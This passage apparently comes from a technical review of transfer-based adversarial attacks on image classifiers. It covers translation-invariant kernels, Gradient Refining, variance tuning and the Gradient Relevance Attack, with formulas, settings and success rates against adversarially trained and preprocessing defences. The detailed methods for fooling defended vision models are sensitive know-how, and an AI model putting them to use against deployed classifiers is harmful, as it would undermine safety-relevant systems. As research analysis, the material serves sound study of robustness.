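The linear and Gaussian kernels give less weight to larger shifts, to keep the attack effective on the unshifted image. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DI with momentum fooled eight defences on an average of 19.7% of images. Adding a uniform kernel raised this to 29.8%, a linear kernel to 40.0% and a Gaussian kernel to 41.1%. For the single-step attack, the linear kernel did best, at 27.5% against 24.8% for the Gaussian. The remaining experiments used the Gaussian kernel.

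The paper's formula for the Gaussian width appears to contain an error. It sets σ = k/√3 and says this makes the kernel's radius three widths, but that would require σ = k/3. For k = 7, the printed formula gives a width of 4.0 pixels and the stated radius gives 2.3. A shift of seven pixels in one direction therefore gets 22% of the central weight under the printed formula, but 1% with σ = k/3. Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, follows the stated radius. Its version of TI has a default kernel length of 15 and a radius setting of 3, for which its documentation cites the same passage of the paper. Xiang and colleagues repeat the printed formula for their own method, so an attack built from the text of either paper may blur the gradient much more than one built from the library.

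### Results on eight defences

The main experiments used 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of 16, ten steps and, for DI, a probability of 0.7. The eight defences were three adversarially trained networks, the three best entries from the 2017 competition, JPEG compression, and total variance minimisation, which reconstructs a simplified image before classifying it. Dong and colleagues computed the attacks on four ordinary networks at once and counted every image that a defence misclassified:

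| Defence | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with TI | MI-FGSM with DI | MI-FGSM with DI and TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (ens3) | 50.5% | 76.4% | 66.0% | 84.8% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (ens4) | 48.3% | 74.4% | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 32.8% | 69.6% | 45.9% | 78.0% |
| Denoising network | 38.6% | 73.3% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 68.3% | 51.7% | 81.4% |
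| JPEG compression | 67.7% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Total variance minimisation | 50.1% | 72.1% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Third-placed competition entry | 43.9% | 71.4% | 63.7% | 83.1% |
| Average | 45.6% | 72.8% | 61.9% | 82.0% |

TI alone did better on average than DI alone, and adding it to DI raised the average by 20 percentage points. The gains were largest against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 (32 points) and against random resizing and padding (30 points), which uses the same network as its classifier. The gain was only 0.9 points against JPEG compression, which was already by far the easiest defence to fool with DI. The combined attack fooled the other seven defences about as often as it fooled JPEG compression. TI helped more against JPEG compression in other settings, adding 9.5 points without DI and between 4.9 and 8.5 points with DI and a single surrogate.

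The number and choice of surrogates still matter a lot. The combined attack's average success rate over the eight defences was 41% with Inception-v3 alone and about 61% with Inception-ResNet-v2 alone. All four surrogates had ordinary training, and the kernel can weaken the attack when the surrogate is adversarially trained.

The gains also depend on how the attack limits the perturbation. Dong and colleagues repeated the experiments with a limit on the perturbation's overall length, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 10 per pixel value, instead of a limit on each value. In the four-surrogate setting, TI then raised the average success of DI from 49.9% to 62.4%, but success against JPEG compression fell from 60.3% to 58.4%. For the single-step attack, TI raised the average only from 20.9% to 21.8%, compared with 21.4% to 36.0% under the per-value limit. Attacks under an overall limit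 usually rescale the gradient instead of taking its sign. Part of TI's benefit may therefore come from correcting the signs of pixels whose own gradients are small, like the middle pixel in the example. This cannot explain all of the benefit, because the iterative attacks gained under both limits.

### Kernel size

Dong and colleagues used a 15 × 15 kernel against the defences. They had tested kernel lengths from 1 to 21 on five of the eight defences, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and found that success rose up to a length of 15 and then levelled off. For attacks on ordinary networks they used a 7 × 7 kernel, which corresponds to shifts of at most three pixels. In line with their account of transfer, they reasoned that ordinary networks already rely on similar parts of the image, so the perturbation can be more specific to the surrogate.

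Adding the smaller kernel to DI changed the success rate by between −3.9 and +2.8 points on the four ordinary networks that took turns as surrogates. But it raised the rate by 11 to 12 points on VGG-16 and 8 to 10 points on ResNet-v1-152, two older networks that never served as surrogates.

### Different regions or coarser patterns

The kernel can also be understood as a low-pass filter, which keeps patterns that change slowly across the image and removes those that change quickly. The weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 turn a row that alternates between +1 and −1 into zeros and leave a constant row unchanged. A 15 × 15 Gaussian kernel with a width of k/3 keeps about 19% of the strength of a wave that repeats every 8 pixels and about 90% of one that repeats every 32 pixels. The 7 × 7 kernel keeps about 74% of the 8-pixel wave. On this reading, the larger kernel works against defences because they are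 vulnerable to coarse patterns, and the smaller one suits ordinary networks because fine patterns transfer between them too.

Smoothing was used before TI, with other justifications. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, published in 2018, found that an attack transferred better if it penalised non-smooth perturbations. Later that year, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) described in *CAAD 2018* how they won both attack tracks of a successor to the 2017 competition. Their targeted entry blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter. They hoped that more regular gradients would generalise better, but called the effect "not well-understood". In their ten-step tests, with a limit of 32, blurring raised targeted success against the denoising defence from 0% to 62.9%. That defence shared at least one network with the surrogates, but success also rose from 0.12% to 29.6% on NASNet, an ordinary network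 that was not one of the surrogates.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested the low-pass idea directly. They used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, to restrict MI-FGSM to chosen parts of the spectrum. They compared four versions of the attack, restricted to low, middle, high or randomly selected frequencies. Each version kept the same number of components, 18% of the total in the main comparison. If a restriction helped only by shrinking the search space, all four should have helped about equally.

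The low-frequency attack always outperformed the other three. It was also much more successful than the unrestricted attack against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 and against the four best competition defences placed in front of that network. These defences were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an ordinary network. However, the restriction did not improve transfer between ordinary networks. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the tests with a 7 × 7 Gaussian blur and with perturbations that they shrank and then enlarged.

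These results favour the low-pass explanation over the one that motivated TI. The frequency masks and the shrinking and enlarging have the same selective effect against defended models without averaging over shifted images. The shifts in TI are also very small. Seven pixels is 2.3% of the width of a 299-pixel image, too little to move a perturbation from one part of an object to another. Dong and colleagues' maps do not show that such small shifts can compensate for the difference between defended and ordinary models.

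Some of the evidence fits less well. The conclusion about ordinary networks rests on a single target, NASNet, and TI's gains on VGG-16 and ResNet-v1-152 suggest that some ordinary networks are also more vulnerable to smoother patterns. The methods also differ. The frequency experiments filtered the finished perturbation as well as the gradient, whereas TI takes the sign after smoothing, which brings back sharp edges. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) suggests that this difference matters. It applied Gaussian blurs to perturbations generated by a neural network and found that a kernel of size 3 worked best against adversarially trained models, while larger kernels weakened the attack.

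The proposed explanations for why defended models are weak at low frequencies depend on the type of defence. *Guessing Smart* (2018) observes that most of the winning competition defences were built to filter out high-frequency noise, so they would let coarse patterns through. For adversarial training, Sharma and colleagues suggest either that robustness to low frequencies is inherently difficult or that the training examples seldom contain such patterns, but their experiments do not distinguish between the two. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less successful, even against an adversarially trained network.

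Coarser patterns are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that their low-frequency perturbations were perceptible at the usual limit of 16, but did not change what a person would recognise in the image. TI perturbations also become smoother as the kernel grows, so two attacks with the same limit on pixel changes may not be equally hard to notice.

### Rotation and scaling

Xiang and colleagues extended TI from shifts to rotations and changes of size. An ordinary convolution cannot represent a rotation, because a rotation moves pixels near the edge further than those near the centre, so they converted the gradient to polar coordinates, with distance from the centre along one axis and angle along the other. Rotating the image by 10 degrees then moves every entry by the same amount along the angle axis, so a second kernel can average over rotations just as the first averages over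 shifts.

Changes of size fit this scheme less neatly. Enlarging an image by 5% moves a pixel 20 pixels from the centre outward by one pixel, and a pixel 140 pixels from the centre outward by seven. The method treats both as the same shift along the distance axis, which is reasonable only for slight changes. The complete estimate of the gradient is:

G = P⁻¹( Λ′ ∗ P( Λ ∗ ∇J(x, y) ) )

Here Λ is the kernel for shifts, P converts to polar coordinates, Λ′ is the kernel for rotation and scaling, and P⁻¹ converts back. Both kernels are 15 × 15 Gaussians. The method still needs only one gradient per step, and it extends the assumption in line 3 to rotated and rescaled images.

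Xiang and colleagues computed attacks on three ordinary networks at once and tested them on six defences, counting only images that the defence classified correctly before the attack. All three attacks below include momentum and DI:

| Defence | DI | DI with TI | DI with the affine-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.2% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 14.2% | 39.9% | 42.6% |
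| JPEG compression | 83.4% | 84.5% | 89.1% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 69.8% | 65.8% | 72.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | 83.8% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| RandMix (randomised discretisation) | 52.5% | 51.3% | 60.7% |
| Average | 64.0% | 67.6% | 72.9% |

TI adds far less here than in the 2019 experiments, and its average gain comes entirely from attacks on adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. On the other five defences, TI slightly lowers the average success rate, from 73.9% to 73.1%. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the only surrogate, it lowers success on four of the six defences.

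One likely reason is that the JPEG and bit-depth defences in this experiment prepared images for an ordinary Inception-v3, and going by the frequency results, smoothing should help little against an ordinary network. The slight fall on the ensemble adversarially trained network does not fit this explanation, although TI did raise success on that network from 54.7% to 60.9% with the single surrogate. The affine-invariant kernels improved on both DI and TI for every defence in the table, so the polar smoothing adds something the shift kernel does not.

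Their kernel tests are also relevant to the low-pass interpretation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and no transformation of the finished image, replacing the Gaussian kernels with uniform ones, which blur more heavily, raised success on the adversarially trained network from 39.2% to 52.3% but lowered it on the ordinary Inception-v4 from 69.3% to 48.5%. As the kernels grew beyond 15 × 15, success levelled off or declined on most models but kept rising on the adversarially trained network. In the 2019 comparison, however, uniform kernels did worst against all eight defences when combined with DI, so the best amount of blur seems to depend on the rest of the attack.

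The extension was originally meant to make adversarial images survive rotation, shifting and rescaling. Over a range of such changes, the version with DI fooled Inception-v3, its own surrogate, on 94.0% of images on average, compared with 77.9% for Expectation over Transformation. It took 566 seconds to produce 1,000 images, while Expectation over Transformation took 56,580. Much of the difference in time comes from the settings, because Expectation over Transformation used 50 steps with 50 sampled copies at each, and the version with DI used ten steps with one gradient each.

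Xiang and colleagues also printed the images and photographed them at an angle of about 15 degrees and at 80% of their original size. Inception-v3 correctly classified 15.3% of the photographs of DI images, 7.6% with TI added and 5.6% with the affine-invariant kernels. This again tests only the surrogate itself, but it suggests that smoother perturbations survive printing and photography better.

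## Gradient Refining: averaging out misleading gradients

DI relies on a single random draw at each step. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) argues that random transformations sometimes add components to the gradient that hurt transfer, and that the TI kernel magnifies the randomness. Gradient Refining draws several transformed copies at every step and averages their gradients, so that the harmful components cancel and the useful ones remain.

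They call the harmful components "negative" gradients and define them only by their effect, as random information in the gradient that hinders transfer. The term does not refer to the sign of the gradient values, since lowering a pixel value can fool a target just as well as raising it.

### The algorithm

At each step, the attacker makes n transformed copies of the current image, T₁(xₜ; p) to Tₙ(xₜ; p). The attacker computes a gradient through each copy, smooths it with the TI kernel W and averages the results:

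gᵣ = (1/n) · Σᵢ W ∗ ∇ₓJ(Tᵢ(xₜ; p), y)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gᵣ)

The method is the ordinary combination of DI and TI when n = 1, and DI with averaging when the kernel is removed. The step size is the usual ε/T.

With momentum, the attacker adds the average to the running total, gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + gᵣ, and takes the sign of the total. The printed algorithm omits MI-FGSM's division by the sum of absolute values, which keeps large gradients from dominating. Without this division, the first steps would add little to the total, because the gradient is small while the surrogate still gives the correct label a high probability.

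Smoothing is a weighted sum, so blurring the average gives the same result as averaging the blurred gradients, and one blur per step is enough. The attacker can also compute fewer gradients. Wang and colleagues set p to 0.7, so about three copies in every eleven are the unaltered image. These copies all give the same gradient, which only has to be computed once per step and makes up about 30% of the average.

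Expectation over Transformation and Huang's 2017 competition entry had already used this averaging. Wang and colleagues explained what goes wrong with a single draw and tested averaging in combination with DI, TI and momentum.

### One pixel, five draws

Suppose five copies give one pixel gradients of +3, −1, +2, −2 and +1 millionths. Their average is +0.6 millionths, so Gradient Refining raises the pixel value. An attack that used only one of these copies would lower it by a full step two times in five.

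Averaging makes such errors rarer but does not eliminate them. If these five values were the only possible ones and equally likely, the average of eleven independent draws would still have the wrong sign about one time in eight. Averaging helps only at pixels where the draws differ in sign, because if a pixel's draws were all positive, one copy would do as well as eleven.

"Wrong" here means only that a draw disagrees with the average over many draws on the surrogate. That average may not be right for the target.

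### A shared direction and a residual

The same reasoning applies to the whole gradient. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, set out a simple model of it for attacks that average over random crops, and the model carries over to resized copies. It divides the gradient from copy k into two parts:

gₖ = s + rₖ

Here s is the shared direction, the average over all possible random draws, and rₖ is the residual, which depends on the particular draw. When an attacker averages K gradients, s stays the same and the residuals partly cancel. Let σ² be the average squared length of a residual and ρ the average correlation between the residuals of two different copies. Then the variance of the averaged gradient, meaning the average squared distance between it and s, is at most

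σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

This bound follows from expanding the squared length of the sum of K residuals. K of the terms are products of a residual with itself, and each equals σ² on average. The other K(K − 1) terms are products of residuals from two different copies, and each is at most ρσ² on average. Averaging the gradients divides the sum by K and its squared length by K², which gives the bound.

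| Copies (K) | Variance left if σ² = 1 and ρ = 0 | Variance left if σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | at most 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.09 | at most 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.07 | at most 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | at most 0.21 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the bound never falls below 0.2, however many copies the attacker draws.

This floor is one possible reason extra copies eventually stop helping, as they did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. They did not propose this explanation, and it needs an extra assumption. If the attacker draws each copy independently, the residuals around their own average are uncorrelated, so the ρ = 0 column applies and there is no floor. A floor appears only if the draws depend on one another or if s is something other than the surrogate's own average.

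The second possibility is more relevant to transfer. If s is the direction that would work best on the target, the residuals of all the copies contain the same error, because every copy passes through the same surrogate and the same kind of transformation. With ρ = 0.2, a fifth of the squared error is common to all copies, and averaging can remove only the other four fifths. The common part is what was earlier called bias, and the rest is variance. Jiang and Chen have since measured a version of each directly.

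### Experiments and results

Wang and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images, five from each of the 1,000 categories, resized to 224 × 224. The perturbation limit was 16 and the attacks took eight steps. The kernel was 5 × 5, much smaller than the 15 × 15 kernel that Dong and colleagues used against defences. ResNet-101 was the surrogate in the main tests. The targets were two ordinary convolutional networks, DenseNet-161 and Inception-v4, and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The success rates include every image that the target misclassified.

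To choose the number of copies, they tried odd numbers from 1 to 15. Success on the targets rose at first and levelled off after 11, so they used 11 in the other experiments:

| Attack on ResNet-101 | Copies per step | DenseNet-161 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 72.6% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 57.4% |
| DI | 11 | 76.9% | 64.8% | 38.1% | 59.9% |
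| DI with TI | 1 | 74.4% | 65.5% | 40.8% | 60.2% |
| DI with TI | 11 | 85.1% | 76.3% | 46.4% | 69.3% |
| DI with TI and momentum | 1 | 90.5% | 82.6% | 55.3% | 76.1% |
| DI with TI and momentum | 11 | 94.9% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 82.1% |

Averaging raised success in every comparison, and white-box success stayed above 99.8%. The average gain was 2.6 percentage points for DI alone (less than one point on the adversarially trained network), 9.1 points for DI with TI, and 5.9 points for DI with TI and momentum. Adding momentum had left less room for improvement, and the gain was about the same with it (25%) as without it (23%) when measured as a share of the images that failed to fool the target before averaging.

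The two techniques also worked better together than separately. Adding TI to DI raised the average by 2.8 points with one copy per step and by 9.3 points with eleven.

Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging makes the perturbation harder to see. With ResNet-101 and VGG-16 as joint surrogates, DI with averaging and DI with TI transferred about equally well, succeeding on 70.0% and 69.9% of images respectively. In their example images, the perturbation from DI with averaging was less visible as measured by LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look. A few examples cannot show that this holds in general, but it would fit the earlier observation that TI produces coarser and more noticeable patterns.

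### Why the gains level off

A plateau after 11 copies does not show that there is a floor. If the residuals are uncorrelated, averaging 11 copies already removes 91% of the variance, and going to 15 removes only about another 2% of the original variance, so an experiment that stops at 15 would probably show a plateau either way. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring the gradients themselves, or at least testing far more copies to see whether success keeps rising.

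The number of copies at which success stops rising may also depend on the transformation. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes an attack in which a trained network selects a combination of transformations for each image. Its average success against eleven defences was 61.0% with five copies per step, 68.2% with ten and 71.3% with fifteen. The gains shrank, but success was still rising at a point where Gradient Refining had levelled off.

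In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for such differences. They treat each transformation, combined with the surrogate, as one member of an implicit ensemble. The members share all their weights, so they differ only in how the surrogate's early layers respond to the altered image. If two transformed copies look different to a person but produce nearly the same response in those layers, their gradients will also be nearly the same, and the second copy adds little. If so, random resizing and padding could stop adding new information sooner than a more varied set of transformations.

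A comparison with a second surrogate suggests that all the copies share some errors. When Wang and colleagues added VGG-16 as a surrogate and drew only one copy per step, DI with TI reached an average success rate of 69.9%, compared with 69.3% for eleven copies on ResNet-101 alone. For DI without TI, the second surrogate helped far more than the extra copies, at 67.1% against 59.9%. Eleven copies did slightly better only with momentum, at 82.1% against 80.8%. A second network has different weaknesses, so it can cancel errors that appear in every copy passed through ResNet-101. The gain may also come from VGG-16 resembling the targets more closely than ResNet-101 does.

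### The 2021 competition

Wang and colleagues entered a version of the attack in a computer vision competition at CVPR 2021. The organisers set no limit on the perturbation, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021). In the final stage, they ran each team's attack on 5,000 private images, and human judges scored the successful adversarial images on image quality and whether the content was unchanged. Wang's team came fourth overall and second in success rate, at 95.48%.

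The winning team used DI, TI and momentum with a single copy per step. It tried seven perturbation limits, from 4 to 64, and chose the smallest at which the attack fooled a separate set of its own models. Wang and colleagues used nine copies per step, 40 steps, a limit of 32 and an ensemble of at least five surrogates. They left out momentum because they found it made the perturbation more visible.

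The winning team also reported an average quality score, out of 5, for the images that fooled the target. Their own images scored 2.85 and the runner-up's scored 2.3. The same formula gives about 1.9 for Wang and colleagues, whose high success rate therefore came with noticeably poorer images. This is unsurprising at twice the usual limit.

Wang and colleagues describe their result as second among 1,558 teams, and the winners' paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), gives a total of 1,559. However, Chen and colleagues counted 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams, so the larger figures presumably include teams that registered but submitted nothing. The second place shows that the complete attack was competitive, but not how much averaging contributed, because the entries differed in their surrogates, limits and numbers of steps.

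### Harmful gradients or merely noisy ones

The results support Gradient Refining better than they support its explanation, that some gradients are misleading. Wang and colleagues measured success rates but did not compare gradient directions. Higher success after averaging is consistent with some components pointing away from the direction that fools the target, but it is equally consistent with the weaker claim that the residuals are unrelated to the target. Such noise would help as often as it hurt, but it would still weaken the attack because every pixel moves by a full step whether or not its direction is reliable.

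Averaging also cannot distinguish useful gradient components from harmful ones. It keeps the components that the copies share and shrinks the rest. A weakness that only the surrogate has may appear in every copy and survive, while a useful component that appears at only one image size will shrink. The method relies on shared components being useful, which may often be true, but the experiments do not test it.

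Researchers can test the claim directly because they have full access to the models used as targets in experiments. For each transformed copy, they could compute the surrogate's gradient and compare its direction with that of the target's gradient at the same image. If the claim is right, the gradients of some copies should have components that consistently oppose the target's gradient, and these components should be smaller in the average. Jiang and Chen have compared surrogate and target gradients in this way, but they compared averaged DI with no DI, not with a single random draw.

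The claim about the TI kernel is doubtful if taken literally. The kernel's weights are positive and add up to one, so smoothing cannot increase the total squared size of the residual, but it can increase the residual relative to the shared direction. Suppose that the shared gradient along a row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1, and that one random draw adds a residual of +0.5 at every pixel. The gradient is then +1.5, −0.5, +1.5, −0.5, and its signs match those of the shared gradient. A kernel with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 removes the alternating part and leaves +0.5 at every pixel, so the signs now match those of the residual instead.

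This would explain why averaging helps more with TI than without it, provided that the residuals from random resizing are coarser than the shared gradient. That could be tested by comparing the spatial frequencies of the two. Wang and colleagues infer the magnification only from the larger gain.

There is also less reason to use the kernel once an attack computes many gradients per step. Dong and colleagues introduced it to avoid computing a separate gradient for each shifted copy. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, found that shifting the image made a stronger attack than smoothing the gradient. An attacker who already draws eleven copies could shift each by a different amount without computing any more gradients.

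### Eleven gradients against one

The main comparison also gives the refined attack more computation. It computes 11 gradients at each of eight steps, or 88 in total, while the baseline computes eight in total. The results show that 88 gradients work better than eight, but not that averaging 11 at a time is the best way to use the other 80.

Momentum is an alternative that takes much less computation, because it needs no additional gradients. With a single copy per step, DI with TI and momentum reached 76.1%, compared with 69.3% for eleven copies without momentum, and it did better on all three targets. However, momentum may also help by making the total perturbation larger, which complicates the comparison.

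A plain attack could instead use the 88 gradients to take 88 steps of about 0.18, each with a new random copy, rather than eight steps of 2. Xie and colleagues' experiments with different settings suggest that this would be a strong alternative. Extra steps generally improved transfer with DI and also reduced the advantage of the version with momentum. Smaller steps improved the version with momentum and made little difference to the version without it. In the 2021 competition, the fifth-placed team used 100 steps with one transformed copy each and reported that more steps gave better transfer.

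A fair test would therefore fix the total number of gradients and compare several ways of using them: many copies in few steps, one copy in many steps, and fewer copies on several surrogates. Each version would use the same transformations, kernel and perturbation limit, but its own best step size. Plotting success against the number of gradients would be even better, because the best choice may change with that number.

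No published test of this kind appears to cover Gradient Refining itself. In the closest test, Li and colleagues examined three other attacks that average gradients over randomly altered copies of an image and add other components. For each attack, they built a baseline that used the same kind of random alteration and the same number of gradients per step, but only averaged the gradients. They used each of ten models in turn as the surrogate, with 100 steps, a perturbation limit of 8 and 5,000 images that all ten models classified correctly. Averaged over the surrogates, each baseline fooled the target models more often than the corresponding attack. Li and colleagues concluded that random alteration and averaging may account for most of these attacks' success, whatever explanations their inventors gave.

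That result supports Gradient Refining, because the technique is nearly the same as one of the plain baselines. It does not support the idea of negative gradients, which the baselines don't use. It also leaves open whether the technique uses computation efficiently, since Li and colleagues kept the number of gradients per step equal and did not compare using many copies with taking many steps.

Some later papers at least hold the number of copies equal. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* allows each method at most five copies per step. Liu and colleagues also argue for equal numbers, because otherwise an improvement could come from the extra copies rather than a better transformation. Zhao and colleagues instead vary the number of steps in their comparison of crop-averaging attacks. A newer attack with 100 steps of ten crops each did better than an older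 one with 500 steps of one crop each, but it used 1,000 crops in total against 500 and had other improvements too.

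## Correcting the gradient with nearby points

An attacker can also get several different gradients for one image without resizing or moving it, by adding a little random noise to every pixel value and computing a gradient at each noisy version. As with Gradient Refining, averaging these gradients should cancel components that hurt transfer. Noise is simpler than resizing because each noisy pixel comes from a single original pixel and passes its gradient back unchanged.

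### Variance tuning

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM use gradients only at the images along the attack's own path. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also looked at the surroundings of each image. They defined a correction that compares the average gradient around an image with the gradient at the image itself:

V(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(x + rᵢ, y) − ∇J(x, y)

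Each rᵢ is an array of noise drawn uniformly between −βε and +βε. Wang and He set N to 20 and β to 1.5, so with the usual perturbation limit of ε = 16, the noise changes each pixel value by up to 24. The noisy images can therefore exceed the limit, but they serve only to compute gradients, and the adversarial image stays within that limit.

Wang and He call V the gradient variance, a confusing name because V is an array of signed differences, one for each pixel value. In the terms used earlier, it estimates bias, not variance.

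The attack adds this correction to the gradient in MI-FGSM's running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

The correction comes from the previous step and is zero at the first step. Suppose a pixel's gradient at the previous step was −2 millionths, while its average gradient at points near the image was +1.5 millionths. The correction is the difference, +3.5 millionths. If the pixel's gradient at the current step is −1 millionth, the corrected value is +2.5 millionths, so this step raises the total instead of lowering it.

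Each step computes 21 gradients, one at the current image and 20 at points around it, whereas MI-FGSM computes only one. In Wang and He's tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, even noise of at most 3.2 per pixel value improved transfer considerably. Success on ordinary networks peaked with a noise limit of 24, and sampling more than 20 points added little.

### The previous step's correction or the current one's

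If the attack used the current step's correction instead, the gradient at the current image would cancel out:

∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(xₜ + rᵢ, y)

Only the plain average over the noisy images would remain, so the attack would be Gradient Refining with noise in place of resizing. It would compute one fewer gradient per step.

Published descriptions differ on which step's correction the update uses. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the update with the previous step's correction, as in the original algorithm. The formula in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the current step's. The formula alone is not enough to determine which version produced the benchmark's results.

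Momentum makes the two versions more alike than they look. Write Gₜ for the gradient at the image after t steps and Aₜ for the average around it. If μ is 1 and the attack skips the division by the sum of absolute values, the running total develops as follows:

- After the first step it is G₀.
- After the second it is G₀ + (G₁ + A₀ − G₀) = G₁ + A₀.
- After the third it is G₂ + A₀ + A₁.

Each step replaces the previous image's own gradient with the average gradient around that image. The total is therefore a sum of neighbourhood averages plus the newest raw gradient. In the real attack, each step divides by a different number, so the cancellation is incomplete and some of the old raw gradients stay in the total.

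On this analysis, the delay has no obvious benefit, and a later experiment suggests it is harmful. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, computed attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on eight other networks. Variance tuning succeeded on 48.1% of images on average, while a plain average of 20 noisy gradients, combined with momentum, succeeded on 63.7%. The plain average probably used somewhat stronger noise, up to 32 instead of 24, which may explain part of the difference.

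### The Gradient Relevance Attack

Zhu, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (2023), also objected to the delay, on the grounds that the surroundings of the last image do not show how the loss changes around the current one. Their attack samples around the current image and mixes the resulting average A with the current gradient G:

s = (G · A) / (‖G‖₂ · ‖A‖₂)

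W = s · G + (1 − s) · A

The weight s is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, s is 1 and the attack uses the current gradient. If they are at right angles, s is 0 and the attack uses only the average. The reasoning is that a gradient needs little correction when it points in a similar direction to those around it, but is less reliable than an average over 20 points when it doesn't.

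Suppose an image has only two pixels, the current gradient is (3, −1) and the average is (1, 1). The cosine s is about 0.45, so the mixture is 0.45 · (3, −1) + 0.55 · (1, 1), or about (1.9, 0.1). The second component is now slightly positive, so that pixel goes up instead of down. In a real image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, a bumpy loss could make s much smaller, which would bring the mixture close to the average.

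Zhu and colleagues also tried computing a separate weight for each of the 20 neighbours. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this averaged 71.7% over seven networks, slightly worse than the 72.6% for the single weight.

The second part of the attack deals with pixels whose updates keep changing direction. Zhu and colleagues found that five existing attacks changed pixel values by only 10 to 11 on average, although ten steps of 1.6 could have reached the limit of 16. In a closer look at MI-FGSM and one other attack, they found that over 95% of pixels were still changing at the end, but more than half of the update signs were still flipping between steps, so many of the changes cancelled out.

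Their remedy is to give each pixel value its own step size. The attack multiplies that step by 0.94 whenever the sign of the value's running total changes. After five sign changes, the step is about 1.17 instead of 1.6, and after nine, the maximum, it is still 57% of its original size. The method resembles the shrinking steps that Tao and colleagues later tested, but the correction is mild. Varying the factor between 0.5 and 1, where 1 switches the correction off, changed average success by only a few percentage points, so most of the gain must come from the sampling.

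Like variance tuning, the attack uses 20 samples and 21 gradients per step, but it draws the noise from a much wider range, changing each pixel value by up to 56. Zhu and colleagues attribute the wider optimal range to their weighting, which they think lets the attack use less familiar points around the image without becoming weaker.

### Results with and without DI and TI

Both papers used 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation limit of 16 and ten steps, and Zhu and colleagues took over the earlier results for variance tuning. They also combined their attacks with three techniques at once: DI with a probability of 0.5, TI with a 7 × 7 kernel, and scale invariance (SI), which averages gradients over five copies whose pixel values are divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. These are the success rates on undefended targets with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. All the attacks include momentum:

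| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 43.6% | 42.4% | 35.7% | 40.6% |
| Variance tuning | 71.7% | 68.1% | 60.2% | 66.7% |
| Gradient Relevance Attack | 87.1% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| MI-FGSM with DI, TI and SI | 85.4% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| Variance tuning with DI, TI and SI | 88.6% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| Gradient Relevance Attack with DI, TI and SI | 92.7% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 92.1% |

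Variance tuning raises the success rate of MI-FGSM by 26 points without the transformations but only 5 with them. For the Gradient Relevance Attack, the gains are 43 and 11 points. The gains have to shrink somewhat, because the transformations leave fewer failures to fix. But variance tuning also fixes a smaller share of those failures, 28% instead of 44%, so noise and transformations seem to correct some of the same errors. The gains shrink less on adversarially trained networks.

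The transformations also take less computation than gradient correction. MI-FGSM with DI, TI and SI needs five gradients per step, one for each scaled copy, and does much better than variance tuning, which needs 21. It comes within about three points of the Gradient Relevance Attack. If the combined attacks compute every neighbouring gradient through all five copies, they need 105 gradients per step.

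Wang and He generally gained 10 to 30 points by adding variance tuning to DI, TI or SI separately. Zhu and colleagues tested how few samples their attack needs. With five per step, it fooled Inception-v4 on 78.1% of images, slightly more than a version of variance tuning that used 20 samples and a stronger form of momentum (76.5%).

### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark compares these attacks on a different surrogate, ResNet-50, and on newer targets. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of through layers of small filters. The last column is the average over all seven undefended targets:

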